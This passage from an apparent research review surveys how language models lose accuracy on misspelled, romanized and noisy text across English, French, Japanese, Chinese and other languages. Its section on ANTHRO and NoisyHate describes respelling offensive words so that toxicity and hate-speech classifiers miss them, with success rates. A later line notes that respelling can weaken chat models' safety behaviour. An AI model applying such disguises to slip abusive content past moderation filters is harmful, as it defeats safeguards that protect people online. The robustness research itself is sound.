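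Models also do worse on romanized messages. *Script Gap* (2025) tested five models on the same health questions in native and Roman script, and their F1 scores averaged 5.4 points lower in Roman script. Many people ordinarily write their language this way, so the lower scores reflect a problem with reading their normal spelling rather than their typing errors.

Within a single alphabet, spelling errors that keep a word's sound may reduce a model's accuracy less than other spelling errors. In Altıntaş and colleagues' Italian tests, the model with Llama 3.2's tokenizer lost 2 percent of its accuracy on phonetic errors and 13 percent on other spelling errors. Most of their other models showed a smaller gap in the same direction, but the model with BLOOM's tokenizer lost more accuracy on phonetic errors.

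### Collecting the variants that people write

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected misspellings that people had actually written, whereas most programs that generate misspellings follow rules researchers made up. Their program, ANTHRO, searched more than 18 million sentences from nine collections, including Reddit posts, Wikipedia comments, tweets and search queries. They chose collections with a lot of abusive text because people who write it often disguise their words. ANTHRO grouped words using an extended version of Soundex, a code for how a word sounds, and kept those within a small edit distance of each other. This produced over 600,000 variants, such as "amaszon" and "ammazon" for "amazon".

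The search is based on what Le and colleagues call the SMS property, which means that two words have a similar sound and a similar meaning but different spellings. A reader who sees "President Trump is a republikan" will hear "republican" and understand the sentence. Homophones such as "to" and "two" lack this property because they differ in meaning. Le and colleagues argue that visual similarity is a less reliable guide, since "gabrage" looks like "garbage" but no longer sounds like it.

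They then checked how many machine-made variants people write. For five offensive words, they counted the variants that at least 50 Reddit commenters had used. For more than 3,000 offensive words, they searched for the variants in 34 million comments on news sites. VIPER, in the table below, is a program that replaces letters with accented ones.

| Source of the variants | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
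|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% |

ANTHRO has an advantage here because all its variants come from text that somebody wrote, so the figures for the other programs are more informative. TextBugger is supposed to imitate human typos, but over 90 percent of its variants never appeared in 34 million comments.

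Le and colleagues also tested whether the variants could mislead classifiers that detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. They used versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained for each task and measured how often a model that had recognized a text as harmful classified it as harmless after respelling. The table gives the average rate over the three tasks, with and without three cleaning steps: removing accents, replacing look-alike characters and running a spelling corrector.

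| Source of the variants | BERT | RoBERTa | BERT, cleaned text | RoBERTa, cleaned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 83% | 79% | 69% | 64% |
| ANTHRO | 75% | 85% | 63% | 84% |
| Both combined | 89% | 92% | 83% | 91% |

The success rates of 83 and 91 percent in the abstract of Le and colleagues' paper are for the combined program on cleaned text. Real variants alone were less successful than TextBugger's against BERT but more successful against RoBERTa. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to capital letters. ANTHRO includes "democRATs" as a variant of "democrats", and RoBERTa distinguishes capitals, whereas this version of BERT converts everything to lower case. Capitalizing a letter doesn't change how a word sounds, so the RoBERTa results overstate the effect of phonetic respelling alone.

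Human raters preferred ANTHRO's real variants to TextBugger's changes. They compared one text from each and judged which better kept the original meaning and which a person was more likely to have written. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means raters always chose ANTHRO, crowdworkers gave it 0.82 for meaning and 0.71 for seeming human, and professional annotators gave it 0.75 and 0.70. Each score rests on only about 50 judgments, but all four differences from 0.5 are statistically significant. Some raters said that ANTHRO's spellings kept the sound, looked like genuine typos or were familiar from Reddit and YouTube.

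*NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, shows the limits of searching by sound. It points out that ANTHRO treats different words with the same code, such as "maim" and "mam", as variants of each other. Ye and colleagues inserted ANTHRO's variants into comments and asked crowdworkers to judge the results, and the workers accepted 78.4 percent (1,339 of 1,707). The researchers sorted the variants into five kinds: repeated letters, missing letters, special characters, mixed capitals and capitals that spell out a second word. None of these involves swapping one letter for another with the same sound, as in "republikan". ANTHRO's collection is therefore better evidence about disguised words in general than about strictly phonetic spelling.

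The success rates are also dated. When Ye and colleagues tried four older attacks on Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google and Jigsaw, each altered comment scored between 0.55 and 0.88 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The original papers had reported scores of 0.27 or less. Those four attacks used machine-made changes, and Perspective's developers had had years to respond to them.

In *AdvCodeMix*, Das, Basak and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on Hindi-English text, where spelling normally varies. Their program respells important words by sound ("gajab", meaning "surprising", becomes "gazb"), repeats letters, or translates a word into the other language. With up to two words changed per sentence, multilingual BERT's F1 score for recognizing sentiment fell from 0.89 to 0.72. With up to eight it fell to 0.48, but the sentences average only 12 words, so little of the original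 may remain. Four other models scored lower than multilingual BERT at every level of change. Das and colleagues do not report separate scores for the three kinds of change, so it is unknown how much of the drop is due to sound-based respelling.

### Errors in Japanese input

*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, October 2026) compares homophones with ordinary typing errors in current models. Mibayashi and Ohshima took 384 multiple-choice questions, 128 from each of three Japanese benchmarks: JMMLU, which tests academic knowledge, JCommonsenseQA, which tests everyday common sense, and JamC-QA, which tests knowledge of Japanese culture. They gave the questions to eleven models with between 0.5 and 20 billion parameters, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Ministral 8B and several models specialized in Japanese. All eleven are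 small by current standards.

A program added five types of error to the questions:

- **Transposition** swaps two keystrokes before conversion. "Sanka" should give 参加 ("participation"), but "sanak" gives 三亜k, which is meaningless.
- **Replacement** puts in a wrong key. "Noseru" ("place on") becomes "nosetu", which converts to の節, an unrelated phrase.
- **Homophone conversion** keeps the keystrokes and picks the wrong word, so that "sanka" gives 酸化 ("oxidation").
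- **Japanese IME conversion** imitates someone who types an English word with Japanese input still switched on. "Minecraft" becomes みねcらft.
- **Full-width conversion** replaces Latin letters and digits with the wide versions that Japanese fonts include. "AI" becomes "ＡＩ", which looks almost the same but consists of different characters.

Each type affected 10 percent of the characters or words it could apply to, and the rule was at least one change per question. The answer choices and the five solved examples in each prompt were left unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the eleven models. Guessing would score 25.

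| Error type | JMMLU | JCommonsenseQA | JamC-QA | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 84.7 | 41.8 | 60.9 |
| Transposition | 53.8 | 73.9 | 40.8 | 56.2 |
| Replacement | 52.1 | 73.0 | 37.4 | 54.2 |
| Homophone | 55.8 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 60.5 |
| Japanese IME | 55.8 | 84.3 | 42.6 | 60.9 |
| Full-width | 55.8 | 84.6 | 42.5 | 61.0 |

Wrong keys lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points and swapped keys by 4.7, while homophones lowered it by only 0.4, or about 18 of the 4,224 answers. The losses were largest on JCommonsenseQA, where wrong keys reduced the accuracy of one GPT-OSS model with extra Japanese training from 93.8 to 68.0 percent.

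Mibayashi and Ohshima suggest that the models could often recover from homophones because the rest of the question contained enough information. In one example, a question about Nintendo consoles begins "As of 2024", and the error turns 現在 ("currently") into 原罪 ("original sin"), which is also pronounced *genzai*. A model still answered correctly, and it would not have needed the damaged word because the question still included the year.

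This explanation is reasonable, but the design of the test probably accounts for much of the result too. The program could only replace words from a predefined list of homophones, so a question with no listed word could not be changed, despite the rule of one change per question. Mibayashi and Ohshima do not report how many questions changed. The scores suggest that very few did on JCommonsenseQA. Six of the eleven models got the same score with and without homophone errors, and the other five each answered one fewer question correctly out of 128. The same problem affects the last two types of error, which can only be made in questions that contain Latin letters or digits.

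Several of the listed pairs are also close in meaning, so exchanging them hardly alters a question. For example, 回答 and 解答 (both *kaitō*) mean "reply" and "solution", and 機械 and 器械 (both *kikai*) mean "machine" and "instrument". The 10 percent rate does not make the error types comparable, because 10 percent of the listed words in a question is usually a single word, while keystroke errors can occur in almost any Japanese text.

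Scrambled keystrokes do more harm because converting them to Japanese script magnifies the error. One wrong letter in English leaves the rest of the word in place, but in Japanese it can change every character and leave a stray Latin letter behind. When "tango" (単語, "word") became "hango", the output was 派n後, which shares no characters with the original. The simulation may exaggerate this, since a real input program would normally convert the "n" in "hango" to the Japanese sign for that sound. A person would also be more likely to notice 派n後 than a well-formed homophone, and correct it before sending.

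Errors made by people seem more damaging, at least for older models. In the Chinese text that Si and colleagues collected, typing errors changed 17 to 19 percent of the characters. A Chinese version of RoBERTa fell from 69.8 to 60.8 percent on reading comprehension. It recognized 78.9 percent of paraphrases in the clean text but 42.8 percent in the retyped text, while its accuracy on sentence pairs that were not paraphrases rose from 65.8 to 81.9 percent. The model apparently treated shared words as a sign of a paraphrase, and the errors removed some of those words. The retyped text contained both wrong word choices and wrong Pinyin, so these scores do not isolate the effect of homophones.

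Si and colleagues also compared the human errors in their data with automatic homophone replacements. Two judges found the human errors more plausible in 87.5 percent of cases. The automatic method often changed one character inside a word. People tended to replace the whole word, which gives the model a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

The effect of a homophone also depends on which word it replaces. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) reports that models that rewrite abusive Chinese comments politely did much worse when a homophone hid the insult itself. In that task the model has to find the disguised word, and the rest of the sentence may offer little help.

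## How much accuracy do language models lose on perturbed text?

Which word contains an error can matter more than the number of errors. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) showed this with BERT, then one of the best language models available. A BERT classifier correctly judged 92.9 percent of sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy fell to 69.0 percent with one typo in the most informative word of each sentence, but only to about 86 percent with one typo in a random word.

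Sun and colleagues used the model's gradients to find the informative words. Gradients measure how much the model's loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) would change if a word's vector changed slightly. A verdict on a film often depends on one or two such words. In one sentence, the tokenizer split the typo "inspird" (for "inspire") into "ins", "##pi" and "##rd", and no other word gave the same information. In another, "it's charming" became "ut's charming", but the classifier's answer stayed the same because "charming" was intact.

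The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent as the number of typos rises.

| Typos allowed per sentence | Most informative words | Random words | Least informative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0 | 86.1 | 91.7 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 74.8 | 89.0 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 87.2 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 39.3 | 83.9 |

Accidental typos alone could hardly push accuracy down to 39.3 percent, because guessing would score about 50 percent. The program picked words at random, but it tried several misspellings of each and stopped as soon as one changed the answer. The 86.1 percent figure therefore underestimates accuracy after one accidental typo. With ten typos, misspelling random words lowered accuracy more than misspelling informative ones, because the program that targeted informative words kept returning to words it had already misspelled.

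Extra letters reduced accuracy the least, and wrong keys reduced it the most. Accuracy fell more on question answering than on sentiment analysis. One typo in a random word of the question cut the share of exactly correct answers from 80.4 to 35.6 percent, probably because a short question depends on nearly every word.

To compare models that start from different levels, researchers often use the relative accuracy drop:

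$$\text{relative accuracy drop}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{perturbed accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

For BERT with one typo in the most informative word, the relative drop in accuracy is (92.9 − 69.0) / 92.9, or 25.7 percent. This measure can understate the damage when there are few possible answers. A classifier guessing at random still answers half of two-way questions correctly, so a fall from 92.9 percent to chance is a relative drop of only 46 percent.

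### Larger models in 2024

Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Falling Short*, tested whether larger models overcome these problems. They gave thirteen tasks to Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, the larger Mixtral 8x7B, and GPT-4 Turbo. Some tasks tested spelling, such as unscrambling "remo" into "more", counting a letter in a word or finding the longest string that two words share. Others were standard benchmarks with perturbed text: MMLU (academic knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming).

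Size helped with spelling. The larger Llama unscrambled more words than the smaller one, and GPT-4 Turbo did better than both and counted letters almost perfectly. But both Llama models struggled with scrambled words of more than 12 letters, and GPT-4 Turbo was right only about half the time on tasks like finding the second letter from the end of a word.

Chai and colleagues damaged benchmark text by either shuffling neighbouring characters or inserting, deleting and replacing characters, with a total probability of 30 percent. GPT-4 Turbo stayed accurate on shuffled text, but insertions, deletions and replacements lowered the accuracy of every model, regardless of size. This is probably because shuffling keeps all the letters, while deletions and replacements remove some of them. Ordinary typing contains far fewer errors, so these results reflect the models' limits more than their performance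 in everyday use.

Results from translation in the same year were more favourable. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared four systems that translate clean text about equally well. They misspelled between 10 and 100 percent of the words and fitted a straight line to the falling scores on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. The line's slope estimates how many points a system would lose if every word contained an error. These are the results from English to French:

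| System | Clean score | Loss from swapped letters | Loss from neighbouring keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS (0.2 billion parameters) | 87.7 | 71.0 | 73.4 |
| NLLB (3.3 billion) | 88.1 | 21.8 | 25.1 |
| Tower (7 billion) | 88.8 | 18.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 4.5 | 8.2 |

When one word in ten has swapped letters, the slopes imply that OPUS, a small model trained on a single language pair, loses about 7 points, while GPT-3.5 loses less than half a point. This difference is not visible in the clean scores alone. None of the three open systems had been specially trained to handle errors.

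Model size does not fully explain the improvement. M2M, a multilingual translation model with 1.2 billion parameters, lost nearly as much as OPUS, while a version of NLLB of about the same size lost only slightly more than the 3.3-billion-parameter version. Peters and Martins do not settle on a cause.

### Keyboard slips in twelve languages

Most tests of this kind use English and choose the wrong letters without regard to how people type. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a program called MulTypo that imitates slips on the keyboard layouts of twelve languages. It makes four kinds of error:

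- **Replacement:** the key directly to the left or right replaces the intended one.
- **Insertion:** a neighbouring key adds a letter after the intended one.
- **Deletion:** a letter goes missing.
- **Transposition:** two adjacent letters change places, but only if a touch typist would use different hands for them, because such swaps usually happen when one hand gets ahead of the other.

Insertions make up about 15 percent of the errors, and the other three kinds about 28 percent each. Longer words attract more typos, so MulTypo chooses a word *w* with probability

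$$P(w)=\frac{\sqrt{|w|}}{\sum_{v}\sqrt{|v|}}$$

where |*w*| is the number of letters in the word and the sum covers all the words in the text. A nine-letter word is thus 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as a four-letter one. Within the word, MulTypo never changes the first letter and favours those near the end. It also leaves numbers alone, whether in digits or in words, because changing them could change the correct answer.

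To test whether MulTypo's typos look natural, Zhao and colleagues showed at least 15 people per language a mix of sentences with typos from MulTypo and from a program that didn't use the keyboard layout. English readers judged 10 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with about 5 of the other program's. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic.

They then tested eighteen open models: three sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 (a mostly English model from the Allen Institute for AI), each in both a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which has extra training to follow requests. MulTypo put typos in 10, 40 or 70 percent of the words.

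The losses varied widely by task. The models were most robust at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the Qwen3 models lost almost no accuracy on this task at the 10 percent rate. On reading comprehension, they fell from just over 50 percent to about 45 at the same rate. Heavy damage reduced accuracy most on mathematics. Qwen3 fell from about 40 percent to 27 with typos in 70 percent of the words, and the instruction-tuned Gemma models from about 48 to 33 with typos in 40 percent. The three Qwen3 models also lost accuracy on AIME, a much harder mathematics competition.

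The next table gives the relative drop, in percent, for each language at the 10 percent rate, averaged over tasks. A minus sign means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| French | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| German | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Greek | −0.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Russian | 11.9 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Arabic | 9.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
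| Bengali | 10.6 | 17.5 | 5.9 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models handle typos best in languages that have plenty of training data and use the Latin alphabet. The overall pattern supports this, although Qwen3 lost less accuracy in Russian than in English. Gemma scored higher in English with typos, but the typos are unlikely to have caused the improvement, so differences of a point or two probably mean little. The tasks also varied by language. Greek had no mathematics test, and Bengali lacked the sentence-pair task, on which typos did the least harm.

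Larger models generally lost less accuracy. The relative drop at the 10 percent rate shrank from 9.9 percent for the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma to 3.7 percent for the largest, and from 9.5 to 4.3 percent in OLMo 2. There was no such trend in Qwen3, where the drops were 5.7, 8.2 and 5.7 percent from the smallest model to the largest.

Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text, but the tuned models often lost as many points to typos as the base models, or more. Some of this is expected, since a model with a higher score has more points to lose. Adding three solved examples to the prompt improved the scores of Gemma and Qwen3 but hardly changed the gap between clean and misspelled text, even though the examples contained typos alongside correct answers and so gave the models a chance to adapt to the errors.

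### Current models

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of mild errors in French. They took 4,200 questions from seven kinds of task and left out apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai") or accents ("ecole" for "école"), or made typos by putting in letters from neighbouring keys. Like MulTypo, their program left numbers alone. Two language models checked that each question still had the same answer, and human reviewers checked a sample. The stronger versions changed 5 percent of the words for apostrophes and 10 percent for accents and typos.

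Six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, lost 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points of accuracy on these stronger versions. Qwen3 32B, for example, fell from 80.7 to 80.0 percent. Wrong keys alone lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 points. For most answers that changed from right to wrong, the model had only slightly favored the right choice over another.

Zhu and colleagues, whose tests of Llama 3.3 were described earlier, found much larger losses in English. They tested seven model configurations on yes-or-no questions about a passage, questions about everyday physical reasoning, questions about how a text continues, and GSM8K mathematics problems. One word in ten had an error. The table gives average accuracy, with the relative drop in brackets.

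| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% (16.2%) | 81.8% (9.6%) |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% (10.2%) | 85.8% (5.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% (9.1%) | 81.8% (6.8%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9% | 73.2% (15.8%) | 70.2% (19.2%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4% | 68.0% (15.4%) | 63.2% (21.4%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% (21.0%) | 53.9% (22.6%) |
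| Mistral 7B | 58.8% | 47.6% (19.0%) | 45.9% (21.9%) |

Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 did worse on misspelled text when it reasoned at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues suggest that reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps instead of correcting it. They also note that GPT-5.4 with reasoning lost more points to wrong-key typos than any other configuration, but the margin was only a tenth of a point, and Llama 3.1 and Mistral lost a larger share of their accuracy.

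The evidence about reasoning is thin. The OpenAI models answered only 100 questions per benchmark, so the difference between the two modes on wrong keys is 23 answers out of 400. Chance can easily shift scores on such small samples. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 scored three points higher on one benchmark after the letters were swapped. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) reports a similar tendency, with reasoning models less robust than others in most of its scenarios, but it tested many kinds of disturbance to AI agents, not just spelling. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.4, so neither result settles how today's strongest reasoning models handle typos.

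Part of the gap between the English and French results comes from numbers, which Zhu and colleagues did not protect from perturbation. Swapping two digits can turn 48 into 84, which changes the problem's correct answer, and no reader could tell that the number had been altered. On GSM8K, character swaps turned a right answer into a wrong one in 77 percent of cases when they changed a number, and in 33 percent otherwise. The mathematics scores therefore count both misreadings and correct solutions to altered problems as errors.

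Numbers are not the full explanation, because GPT-5.4 with reasoning off also lost 6 to 16 points to wrong-key typos on the three benchmarks that are not about mathematics. The French test also differed from the English test in two other ways. It included a check that the damaged questions were still answerable, and it compared the probabilities a model gave to ready-made answers, whereas models in the English test had to write their answers.

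### Has the problem shrunk?

Ordinary typos now cause little loss of accuracy, at least in larger models that read widely used languages. The French results and the translation scores both suggest this, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters lost only about one point on two English benchmarks when the text contained wrong-key typos. BERT-type models are still more fragile. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), which tests how well models find events in Bangla text, reports that the larger BanglaBERT had the best score on clean text but lost 14.6 F1 points on noisy text, while generative models were more stable.

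*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that, among small models built to make quick decisions, larger ones changed fewer of their answers when typos were added. With typos in 20 percent of the characters, a model with 0.8 billion parameters changed 16.0 percent of its answers, one with 4 billion changed 8.0 percent and one with 9 billion changed 6.0 percent.

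Accuracy losses remain large when the damaged word is the only source of information the model needs. The smallest of those decision models changed at most 3 percent of its answers on descriptions of patients, which mention several signs of the same condition. It changed 28 percent on HANS, a test of whether one short sentence follows from another. Zhu and colleagues tested this directly with mathematics problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Swapping letters in the relevant part lowered four models' scores by an average of 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for the irrelevant sentence, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT six years earlier.

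Accuracy also falls steeply as errors accumulate. Qwen3.5 9B solved 84.5 percent of GSM8K problems in clean text, 70.6 percent when one word in ten had wrong-key typos, and 19.1 percent when three in ten did. Few people type that badly, but text from a poor scan can contain as many errors.

Typos remain a problem for models in some writing systems. A Korean syllable is a block of two or more letters called jamo, and one wrong jamo changes the whole block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that such errors still hurt two large models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 235B, more than missing spaces did. In Japanese, as the previous section described, a wrong key can change every character of a word. In Arabic, a missing dot can produce a different word. The Arabic model *Jais 3* (2026) was trained on 5,131 examples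 of questions with typos, mixed dialect and similar faults, so its developers evidently did not expect size alone to solve the problem.

Models of similar size and quality can also lose very different amounts of accuracy to typos, so a high score on clean text does not guarantee a small loss. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on recognizing what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2 7B had the highest accuracy on clean requests, 71.8 percent, but lost almost nine times as much accuracy to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5 7B. Lowercasing the requests made no measurable difference. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) found that typos in legal questions affected three models so unevenly that they may change which model ranks first.

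### Random, natural and worst-case errors

Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo's simulated typing errors with random errors, which ignore the keyboard layout, and with natural errors. The natural errors came from *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025), which collected them from Wikipedia's edit history. They tested Gemma 3 4B and averaged its scores over four languages.

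| Share of words with an error | Task | Random | Wikipedia | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Mathematics | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 10% | Reading | 74.8 | 73.1 | 76.6 |
| 40% | Mathematics | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 40% | Reading | 63.2 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| 70% | Mathematics | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| 70% | Reading | 56.2 | 52.7 | 61.9 |

In mathematics, random errors did the most harm at every error rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because they have seen similar ones in their training data. In reading comprehension, however, realistic errors from Wikipedia edits did more harm than random ones at two of the three rates. Some of these edits go beyond typos and replace a word with one of a different meaning.

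MulTypo's errors were the mildest in 12 of the 15 comparisons that Zhao and colleagues made across five tasks. Losses measured with MulTypo may therefore be smaller than the losses from text people actually write. The Chinese typing errors described earlier also suggest this, since they hurt older models badly.

Tests with worst-case errors, like the attacks on BERT and toxicity classifiers described earlier, show whether any misspelling can make a model fail, while tests with random errors estimate how often it fails on average. Mibayashi and Ohshima cite a 2024 study by Gan and colleagues in which a few adversarial typos substantially reduced language models' reasoning performance. Respelling can also weaken the safety behaviour of chat models.

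The table below puts five of this section's results on the same measure.

| Test | Model | Errors | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | BERT | one typo, most informative word | 25.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | BERT | one typo, random word | 7.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | slips in 10% of words, numbers spared | 3.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3 32B | French variations in 5 to 10% of words, numbers spared | 0.8% |
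| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.4, reasoning on | wrong key in 10% of words | 16.2% |

These accuracy losses can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks, the errors and how the errors were chosen all differ. GPT-5.4's loss is larger than BERT's with a typo in a random word, and far larger than a small Gemma model's, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is more fragile.

Even the amount of damage is hard to compare across tests. Changing one letter in 10 percent of the words alters about 2 percent of the letters if words average five letters. Changing 20 percent of the characters at random damages about two out of three five-letter words. Either could be described as "mild" or "severe" noise in a summary. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) misspells 10, 30 or 50 percent of the words in a question but leaves the answer choices clean, so the same percentage is milder than in a test that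 damages the whole prompt. Some tests measure lost accuracy, while others count changed answers, including changes from wrong to right.

Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) objected in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* that researchers chose the amount and type of noise arbitrarily. They instead modelled errors on those found in collections of corrected writing. Real messages also combine several kinds of variation. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) tested four models on English that had both typos and the grammar of second-language speakers. On questions with fixed answers, the combined loss was usually close to or smaller than the sum of the two separate losses. On open-ended tasks, it varied with the model and the scoring method.

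## How much of the loss is caused by the tokenizer?

When someone types "doctro" for "doctor", the last two letters are swapped and Llama 3.2's tokenizer produces three tokens instead of one. Either change could lower a model's accuracy, and the losses described so far combine both effects. A different tokenizer might keep the word whole, but the letters would still be swapped.

Researchers have tried to separate these effects by giving the same misspelled text to models with different tokenizers, by splitting correctly spelled text into tokens in unusual ways, and by checking how closely a model's losses track the changes in its tokens.

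### Same text, different tokenizers

Published models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3 differ in architecture, training data and length of training as well as in tokenizer, so comparing them reveals little about the tokenizer's effect. For TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differ only in the tokenizer. Each has the design of a small Llama model, with about a billion parameters outside the embedding table. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40 percent of them English and 15 percent each Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. The models also started from matching random values, so a token shared by two vocabularies began with the same vector in both models.

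The test is built on 40 easy questions, written as sentences to complete, such as "The capital of France is". Altıntaş and colleagues chose questions that most of the models answered correctly, so that any harm from an error would show. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and wrote altered versions by hand, with typos, missing accents, emoji and many other changes. The test also has 20 arithmetic questions and 44 on science and technology, for a total of about 5,000 items including the translations and altered versions.

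The table shows the relative accuracy drop as a fraction, so 0.10 means a model lost a tenth of its accuracy on clean text. "Noise" covers typos, wrong keys, scanning errors, look-alike characters, and missing letters or spaces. The last column averages eleven scores, some of which have little to do with misspelling, such as those for mathematical notation.

| Tokenizer | English spelling and grammar errors | English noise | Noise in other languages | Average of all scores |
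|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| ByT5 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Comma | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| XGLM | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Aya | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| All 14 models | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

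TokenMonster, a tokenizer with only 32,000 tokens, all learned from English text, has the smallest average drop. It looks ahead and revises a split before settling on it. It also uses the same token for a word such as "hello" whether the word starts a text or follows a space, while many tokenizers use two different tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency makes the model more robust, though they did not test the idea separately.

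ByT5 is the most useful model for testing whether the tokenizer causes the loss, because its tokens are single bytes and a typo cannot break a word into unfamiliar pieces. On English noise it lost 0.14, close to the average of 0.15, though it should have lost far less than the other models if broken tokens caused most of the loss. It did slightly worse than average on English wrong-key errors (0.19 against 0.18) and typos (0.17 against 0.15), and better on missing letters (0.09 against 0.13). Its advantage was clearer in some other languages. It lost 0.13 on Turkish wrong-key errors and 0.11 on Chinese scanning errors, against an average of 0.24 for each.

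The number of tokens per word on clean text did not predict which models were robust. On average over the five languages, TokenMonster splits a word into 4.4 tokens, while mBERT, which had an average drop of 0.24, splits it into 1.5.

The overall average is a weaker measure of the effect of misspellings than it seems, because it includes text in decorative characters, such as letters in circles or a script typeface. The models lost 0.53 on average on such text, far more than on any kind of typing error. The model with XGLM's tokenizer lost only 0.11, because that tokenizer converts decorative characters to plain letters before it splits the text. XGLM's good overall position depends heavily on this category.

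The average also hides differences in the results on model size. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models with 0.3, 1 and 7 billion parameters, all with Llama 3.2's tokenizer, and found average drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. They conclude that the tokenizer matters more than size. But the average barely changes because decorative characters and missing accents are about as harmful at every size. On English noise the drop fell from 0.20 to 0.15 to 0.09, and on English spelling and grammar errors from 0.14 to 0.12 to 0.05. On English noise, the difference between the smallest and largest models is slightly bigger than that between the best and worst of the 14 tokenizers. For ordinary misspellings, size mattered at least as much as the tokenizer.

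The ranking can also mislead because a relative drop can make a weak model look better. The TokenMonster model answered 88 percent of the clean English questions correctly, and the Gemma 2 model answered 98 percent. After relative drops of 0.10 and 0.16, they would answer about 79 and 82 percent correctly on noisy text, so the Gemma 2 model would still be more accurate despite its larger drop.

Altıntaş and colleagues report another such case, using a method by Phan and colleagues (2025) that converts a trained model's predictions from tokens to bytes without retraining it. Gemma 2's average drop shrank from 0.26 to 0.17, the same as TokenMonster's, but its accuracy on unaltered questions fell from 0.86 to 0.65. By these figures, it would have answered fewer altered questions correctly than before the conversion.

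The test is also small. If a category contains each of the 40 questions once, one changed answer shifts accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, more than the difference between many of the models. Altıntaş and colleagues report that most of the differences they discuss are statistically significant, but models in neighbouring rows of the table have scores too close to rank.

Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, but that meant different amounts of text. A hundred billion tokens come to about 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5's tokenizer, 278 for Comma's and 471 for Gemma 2's. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on identical text to check whether the difference mattered.

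| Tokenizer | Average drop, same number of tokens | Average drop, same text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Comma | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

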